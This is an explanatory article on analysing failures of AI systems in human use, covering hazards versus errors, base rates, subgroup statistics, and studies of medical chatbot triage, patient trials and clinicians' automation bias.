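# How to analyse the failures of AI systems in human use, and who is harmed by them

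## What counts as a failure of an AI system?

An AI system is software that uses a trained model to produce predictions, answers or decisions. In most cases, people type into it, read its output and act on it, usually under an organisation's rules. Failure analysis, a branch of safety engineering, studies how people and machines working together go wrong, what harm follows and what would have prevented it. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, and researchers now apply them to AI. They study the whole human-machine system, which means the model, its users, the people it affects, the procedures, the other software and the organisation around it. The developer, which built the model, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which puts it to use.

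Each step in the following invented case is ordinary. A clinic in Ohio runs a chatbot that tells patients when their next appointment is. A woman who grew up in Portugal and takes a blood thinner asks it for the date of her next blood test, and it answers "03/04". This is correct, because the test is on 4 March and Americans put the month first. But she learned to put the day first, so she reads the date as 3 April and misses the test. Nobody checks her dose, which has become too high, and two weeks later she is in hospital with a bleed.

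An *error* is a wrong state or action, here the woman's belief that her test is in April. A *failure mode* is a specific way a part, step or system can fail to do what it should. The step of telling patients their date has several, and the one here is a date that can be read two ways. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here, a patient who needs a test has the wrong day in mind, and the clinic does not know. The *harm* is the bleed. If her dose had been right, she would have gone a month without a test and come to no harm, but the hazard would have been the same.

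The misreading is possible on only 132 days of the year, because a number above 12 can't be a month and dates such as 03/03 read the same both ways. A tester who tried a booking for 25 March would have found nothing wrong.

Engineers do not all use "fault", "error" and "failure" in the same way. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say that a fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international vocabulary standard in which an error, possibly a human one, comes first and shows up in the software as a fault, which can then produce a failure. Comparing two incident reports therefore requires checking which order each of them uses.

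Whether the chatbot itself failed depends on what it was supposed to do. Avižienis and colleagues say a service fails if it departs from its specification, or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The chatbot met its specification by stating the booked date, but it failed by the second criterion because the clinic wanted patients to come on the right day and never wrote that down. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines failure more narrowly. A component that satisfies its requirements has not failed, even if those requirements lead to something undesirable in the larger system, and there can be no failure if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements.

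General-purpose language models come close to that last position. Khlaaf objects that nobody has defined the conditions under which they should work, which leaves an assessor with too many possible applications to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes adopting a practice from self-driving cars, where developers write down the operating conditions for which the system is designed and an assessor uses that description to look for hazards.

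Starting from hazards avoids some of the argument over who or what failed. In *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method for finding unsafe instructions and missing feedback, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. In their example, engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. They warn analysts against listing causes such as "operator is distracted" as hazards, because that narrows the search too early. The clinic should likewise write down "a patient due for a test has the wrong date" without mentioning the date format, because a patient could also get the wrong date from a rescheduled booking or from a son who passes on the message.

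### Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither implies the other. For example, a chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product on schedule for years while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood.

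The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though none of its parts had broken. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signals as touchdown, which is what its engineers had understood such signals to mean, and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the requirements did not mention the spurious signals.

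Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. The disabled cars brought the ferry service to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices and the ferries had all worked.

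Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees can do their jobs very reliably and still compromise safety, if those jobs serve a goal other than safety. In Ohio, the receptionist marks the woman as absent and gives her slot to the next patient, as the procedure requires. A less reliable receptionist who kept the queue waiting to phone the woman might have prevented the bleed.

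In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another.) They argue that scores for fairness, robustness or alignment describe a component. Responsible design needs these scores, but they do not on their own establish that the system is safe in use. One of the paper's examples is a model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients, using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and would have done so even if it had predicted cost perfectly. This happened even though its developers were explicitly concerned about bias.

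Khlaaf similarly objects to treating "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, as safety. For Khlaaf, alignment concerns what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does it. An alignment researcher could reply that avoiding harm is one of those values. Khlaaf answers that even a specification written to prevent harm needs a separate risk assessment, because well-meant specifications also have unforeseen effects. That seems right, and the clinic's specification was also well-meant.

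These cases show that a system can do harm even when every part of it works correctly, but not how often this happens. Many AI failures are simply bad outputs, and the right fix for those is a better model.

### Three layers of assessment

People who call an AI system safe may differ on what they count as the system. Kroll and colleagues include user interfaces, procurement and staff incentives. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) define the system as the model with any filters around it, and treat the rest as context. The paper, from Google DeepMind, proposes assessing that system in three layers, each of which includes more of the context.

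At the **capability** layer, a tester examines the system and its technical components in isolation. The tester checks whether the system makes factual errors, reproduces stereotypes or performs worse in some languages. The clinic's chatbot passes because its dates are right.

The **human interaction** layer covers whether the system does its job when people use it, for whom it works well, and whether it has unintended effects on users, such as overreliance. The clinic could show fifty patients the chatbot's answer and ask them to mark the day on a calendar. If the group included a few people who write the day before the month, the test would probably reveal the problem within an hour.

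**Systemic impact** is the widest layer and covers the AI system's effects on the society, economy or natural environment around it. Some of these effects emerge only at large scale, but the setting can be as small as one clinic. An assessor in that clinic would want to know whether missed appointments rise after the chatbot replaces the telephone line, and among which patients.

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can indicate whether a model is likely to produce false statements. Whether a reader comes to believe one depends on the reader, the application, and how clearly the application labels synthetic content. Whether public trust in the media suffers also depends on factors such as sharing norms and the existence of fact-checkers. Assessors can work on all the layers at once, and the borders between them are gradual. For example, a gap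 between user groups in an interaction study may be an early sign of unequal effects across a society.

Which organisation is best placed to evaluate an AI system depends on what is being evaluated. Google DeepMind (2023) gave model developers the most responsibility for evaluating capability, application developers the most for human interaction, and outside parties the most for systemic impact. The company that trained the clinic's model, for example, has never met the patients, so it is less able to judge how the model affects them.

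Most assessments cover only the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) called this the "context gap" in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, and according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most evaluations still test isolated prompts and responses. Adding people to a test does not necessarily close the gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises studies with human participants because they typically have them rate the model's outputs as outside observers. For example, a rater who checked "03/04" against the clinic's diary would have marked it correct.

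### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

Many AI systems sort cases instead of answering questions, and analysing their failures requires counting cases. Suppose the clinic's chatbot also flags messages that sound like an emergency, so that a nurse reads them at once. In one month it handles 10,000 messages, of which 100 are truly urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
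| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system produces 495 *false positives*, which are flags where nothing is wrong, and 10 *false negatives*, which are real cases it misses. The *base rate* is the share of real cases among all cases, here 1%.

The software catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags only 5% of the other messages. But only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are real, because non-urgent messages far outnumber emergencies. The nurse opens six or seven flagged messages for each real emergency and may start to skim. On an urgent-care line where 10% of messages are urgent, 900 of every 1,350 flags from the same software would be real, or two in three. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the software classifies 95% of messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

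The table also doesn't show who the ten missed patients are. If 20 of the 100 urgent messages came from people writing in a second language, and 8 of the 10 missed messages were theirs, the software would catch 60% of their urgent messages and 97.5% of everyone else's. Which kind of mistake matters more depends on the use. A false positive at the clinic takes up a minute of a nurse's time, while one in software that looks for benefit fraud can cause an innocent family to lose its income.

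### Who is underserved, and who is affected

An underserved community is a group that has had less access to services, resources or influence, for example because of poverty, race, language, disability or place. President Biden's Executive Order 13985 of 20 January 2021 gave the phrase a general definition in US federal policy: populations that share a characteristic, and geographic communities, that have been systematically denied a full opportunity to take part in economic, social and civic life (Federal Register, 2021). The order's examples, listed in full in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), are Black, Latino, Indigenous, Asian American and Pacific Islander people and other people of colour, religious minorities, LGBTQ+ people, people with disabilities, rural residents, and others whom persistent poverty or inequality has harmed. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*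 (2023) brought the phrase into AI policy without defining it. These orders are no longer in force, but the idea is still useful.

The list gives examples and is not meant to be complete. Another order, on the federal workforce, has its own list, which includes Middle Eastern and North African people, whom the first list does not name. *DEIA Definitions*, a glossary from the US housing department (HUD), reproduces this second list.

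Membership has to vary because it depends on the service and the place. A deaf patient may do badly with the clinic's telephone line and well with its chatbot, and a blind patient may find the opposite. A wealthy farmer two hours from a hospital is underserved in emergency care but can easily get a loan. The woman in Ohio belongs to a linguistic minority there, but in Lisbon she would belong to the majority and would have read the date correctly. An analyst who copied the federal list into the clinic's test plan would have had no row for people who write the day first.

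The people at risk are not always the users. *Appendix A* of the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact" with the system. When a caseworker uses software to screen benefit claims, the caseworker is the user and the claimant may never learn that the software exists. A survey of users would then measure the caseworkers' satisfaction and miss the claimants. Similarly, a clinic patient with no smartphone may ring the old number and find that the chatbot has replaced it. The chatbot's records would not include that patient.

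## What does testing the model alone show?

To test a model alone, a tester gives it inputs with known right answers and counts its mistakes. No patient or nurse reads the output or acts on it during the test.

The inputs should be *held-out cases*, which nobody used in building the model. A model can memorise its training data, so a clinic that tuned its emergency filter on last year's messages and then tested it on them would get an inflated score. This is harder to avoid with language models, because developers train them on much of the internet, which may include the test. For that reason, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published only 112 of the 544 easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test.

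Testers can also check a model's *calibration*, meaning whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A deployer could then use the model's confidence to send only the doubtful answers to a human. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They asked it to judge how urgently patients in short written cases, or vignettes, needed care, and to state its confidence. In their replies to peer reviewers, they report an average confidence of 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones. They could no longer detect this difference when they compared answers to the same vignette. A nurse who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught hardly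 more errors than by checking the same number at random.

A *stress test* uses deliberately awkward inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of answers that moved to a different level of urgency rose from 3% to 13%. They also described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, and all 16 responses included a banner linking to a crisis line. When they added normal laboratory results to the same case, none of the 16 responses included the banner, although such results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. The urgency level was acceptable in all 32 responses, so the accuracy score did not reflect the problem.

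### Small groups and combinations of traits

An average can hide poor performance for one group. The clinic's filter caught 90% of all urgent messages but only 60% of those written in a second language. *Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting performance separately for each group. The calculation is easy, but it is often hard to get enough cases from each group.

Suppose the clinic improves its filter and tests it on 40 urgent messages from people writing in a second language, and it catches all 40. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^40. A filter that misses about 7.2% of urgent messages would therefore still pass the test 5% of the time, and one that misses 3% would pass 30% of the time. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three says that after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

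Getting the limit down to 1% therefore takes about 300 clean cases. Smaller groups wait longer for this evidence that the system works for them. The clinic receives 20 urgent second-language messages a month, so it would need 15 months to collect 300. It receives 80 a month from everyone else, so it would need less than four months for them.

Combining traits makes this worse. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the filter makes no errors on 200 urgent messages. A fifth of the messages are in a second language, a quarter of those come from people over 65, and half of those people are women.

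| Group | Urgent messages | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Second language | 40 | 0 | 7% |
| Second language, over 65 | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Second language, over 65, women | 5 | 0 | 45% |

The number of groups also grows quickly, since five yes-or-no traits make 32 combinations. If a tester examines all 32 and flags any result that would arise by chance one time in 20, they have about an 80% chance of flagging at least one group even if the system treats everyone identically. It helps to decide beforehand which groups matter most and to collect extra cases from them. Statistical models can also use data from related groups, but then the estimate for older Portuguese-speaking women depends partly on an assumption that they resemble other patients.

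Published tests have the same limits. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini each sent all five emergencies to hospital, but having only five cases puts this result in the bottom row of the table. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers for Black and white patients who needed care within 48 hours or sooner. The tool recommended too little urgency in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. The paper acknowledges that this rules out firm conclusions about equity, yet its discussion also credits the tool with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", which the results do not support.

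The same data show an alarming difference by race, which may be due to chance, for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the case included laboratory results, the model rated the urgency too low in one of eight answers for a white patient and four of eight for a Black patient. If five of the 16 answers were going to be wrong whatever the patient's race, chance would split them at least this unevenly 28% of the time. Larger studies have measured real gaps between groups of users, so it makes sense to collect more cases.

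### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Even a large test with separate results for every group can miss a serious fault if it measures the wrong outcome. The standard example is the cost-predicting health model that Kroll and colleagues discuss, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) investigated in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. US health systems used the model's score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

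The researchers obtained the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. At any given score, Black and white patients' care went on to cost about the same, so the model was well calibrated for both groups. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients, 4.8 on average against 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the model gave them lower risk scores. Selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

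An accuracy test could not have found this problem, because the tester would have used the same cost records as the developer for the right answers. Finding it required a second measure of the need the programme was meant to meet. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The original developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A target that combined health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

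A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file, so the count can understate illness among people who lack care. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking blood pressure and laboratory values, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

### How the test format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues' main result drew wide attention: ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patients needed. They had written 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another with findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, the reassuring remark and any obstacle to getting care, which made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses. Three physicians set the right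 answers on a four-level scale:

- A: no appointment needed, keep an eye on it at home
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: have a doctor look at it within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department at once

Ramaswamy and colleagues told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first (the prompt is in their supplement). When only one letter was right, the tool chose it in 93% of cases at level B and 77% at level C, but 35% at level A and 48% at level D.

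The emergency figure comes from 64 responses to variants of four vignettes about two illnesses, 33 of which were under-triaged. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. A peer reviewer objected that the variations had hardly affected the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool got all 128 responses right. Including those would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies the tool would miss, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers included.

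Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the result came from the exam-like prompt. They could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested other leading models. In their first study, five models handled 17 newly written scenarios. The models were right 63.6% of the time under the exam format and 70.1% when the message read like a patient's and they could answer freely. For the asthma case, the researchers changed only the form of the answer and ran each version 25 times per model. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose that letter but also recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. Two Claude models chose emergency care in every run of both versions.

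That suggested that forcing a letter caused the failures. The second study used the original 60 vignettes with six models, and the result reversed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
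| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models missed fewer emergencies when they were forced to answer with a letter. The results differ partly because the first study used different cases and changed several things at once. The scoring also mattered. Two language models had to convert each prose answer into a letter, and every emergency answer they marked too low got a C, "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Much of this advice was scored as C because the scale has no letter for "today". Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they now say that this does not hold in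 general.

Their work makes it hard to treat 51.6% as a stable property of AI models, but it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health. They ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and according to the original study's log, the product used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The models also generated new answers for each format, so a difference between two formats may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. In every format, most runs gave the asthma case without test results a recommendation below D. Ramaswamy and colleagues' physicians, citing guidelines, called that case an emergency, while the physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought C was appropriate, a medical disagreement that running more models will not settle.

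A broader set of cases gives a more reliable estimate. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on respiratory questions. Of the 50 high-risk cases, 4 were under-triaged by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1.

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But the company also described the tool as recommending how urgently users should follow up with a clinician, which is close to a definition of triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that people will bring emergencies to it regardless of the disclaimer.

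Patients could not reply in any of these formats, although 60% of the prose answers in the second study gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discusses the ChatGPT Health study alongside an Oxford trial that gave chatbots to members of the public, and considers real-world triage the decisive test.

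### One right answer and sixteen

A language model can also answer the same question differently on different days. At the clinic, a chatbot that is right 98% of the time would give 200 wrong answers in a month of 10,000 messages. A tester who asks each question once cannot tell whether the chatbot gets the same questions wrong every time.

Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From those runs they estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a set right four times each, for 16 right answers in total. For example, a model that gets a question right in five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick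 four of those runs leave out the wrong answer, so its chance of four right answers is 33%. The score for a set is the product of the chances for its four questions.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter full-set measure. Small differences between models widened on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on full sets.

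Astra scored 92.4% on full sets, whereas its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced about 70% if its errors had fallen at random. The score was higher because Astra got the same few questions wrong nearly every time. A deployer who plans to catch mistakes by asking twice will catch only those that vary between tries. Across all 18 models, consistent and varying errors contributed about equally to the shortfall.

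Wording mattered even between questions that tested the same skill. In one set of four questions on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Answers to it were wrong in 78 of 108 runs, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. A tester who had written only one of those three would have been reassured, like the tester at the clinic who tried a booking for 25 March.

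These scores don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong during development, although most of the 18 models came out later. The questions were also not always easy for people. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked the raters the same question repeatedly, so people may also score lower when they have to answer a question correctly 16 times rather than once.

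### What isolated tests do well

Testing the model alone is quick and cheap. Five members of Ramaswamy's team collected the 960 main responses in three days, starting two days after ChatGPT Health launched, and put no patient at risk. The paper came out the next month. A trial with patients would have taken much longer, and few researchers could ethically give someone having an asthma attack a tool that might tell them to wait.

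Researchers can also repeat a test of the model alone, or rephrase its questions, which they cannot do with a real emergency. Because Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes and responses, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could run the same words through other models and trace the headline result to four cases.

Changing one thing at a time can also locate a fault. Kelly and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason, and its score on full sets of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 97.5%. On questions about images, it rose only from 67% to 70%. A developer who wants the model to count coffee mugs reliably now knows to work on its vision. Once the clinic in Ohio has learned of its date problem, a tester can run every day of the year through the chatbot in a few minutes and list the 132 dates that patients could read two ways. The tester can then change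 the format to "4 March" and run them all again.

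## What goes wrong when people use the model?

A test of the model alone leaves out the patient, who decides what to type and what to do with the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

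*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Oxford trial of how well LLMs help people make medical decisions. The trial asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, including a common cold and a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

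The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups chatted with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions, with no participant in between.

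### Where the right answer got lost

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

For GPT-4o, 29 percentage points disappeared between the first row and the second, and at least 31 more between the second and the third.

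The first loss happened partly because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, but only one of the two messages mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about.

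The models also made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model gave someone in Britain an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

The second loss happened because participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. On average, the models named 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did little better than if they had chosen at random from the suggestions.

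The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which matters more to a patient, and only 43% of all answers on this question were right. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment", which fits the results for naming conditions but not those for choosing care.

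An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison with the model alone somewhat misleading, because experienced people had probably written the queries. This is a fair objection, since GPT-4o reached 94.7% when given complete accounts written by doctors, and few patients could supply such an account. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who had the same scenarios and task.

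The participants weren't ill, and it is hard to say which way that biases the result. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without reading a description, but may be too frightened to type carefully. A bigger limitation is that the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

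### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They took 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Exam questions supply all the relevant facts and a few answers to choose from, so they don't test whether a patient will leave out the decisive symptom or pick the wrong suggestion from a list.

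The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each model ten times per scenario. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants' rates. They were also far too alike, since for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Telling a language model that it has no medical knowledge probably does not stop it from mentioning the symptoms that matter.

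Results differ when the simulated patients are more awkward. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases. Turning the exam question into a conversation changed each model's accuracy by at most six points. When the simulated patients also had cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six. Simulations can therefore reproduce some human difficulties, but the tester has to know which ones to include. For example, a tester at the clinic in Ohio would already have found the date problem if they had thought to simulate a patient who writes dates with the day first.

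### Newer trials with different tasks

Google has run two large trials with somewhat newer models. The first, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four kept asking questions. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a health professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. It made no significant difference whether they followed a standard medical questionnaire or chose their own questions.

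This suggests that a model can recover much of the information that patients leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what participants concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, more than half of GPT-4o's loss occurred when participants drew their conclusions.

The second trial had a more encouraging result for users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) included 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that had detailed instructions to ask them about the visit, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary. The control group used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

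In surveys straight after the conversation, 73.8% of the first group felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Clinicians who didn't know which chatbot had produced a conversation rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the first group's cases and 50.6% of the control group's. They rated both chatbots similarly high for safety.

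The two trials gave people very different tasks. Oxford's participants had to decide whether they needed a doctor, and a wrong decision could have been fatal if the illness had been real. Google's participants had already decided to see a doctor, who could correct any misunderstanding. The trials also measured different outcomes. Tan and colleagues measured how people felt and how clinicians rated the transcripts, and the two were not significantly correlated. They have follow-up surveys for only 95 of the 866 conversations, and no results on patients' health.

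Feeling prepared has some value for a nervous patient, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, yet they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes. Both groups in Google's trial used a chatbot, so the trial shows that good instructions improve a chatbot but does not show that a chatbot is better than a handwritten list.

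### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Professionals also struggle to combine their judgement with a model's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

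One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who got sound advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

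Because every physician had access to ChatGPT, the 14 points may combine two effects. The bad advice may have misled some physicians, while others may have spotted it and missed only the help that their colleagues were getting. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is stronger evidence that bad advice misleads people. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. They would probably have done better than 19.8% with no suggestion. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

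Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while right advice corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that its model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists harmfully adopted the error in 12 of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in a working service and found no sign in doctors' notes that they had copied its assessments.

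People also reject good advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both this mistake and reliance on wrong advice in the same physicians. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

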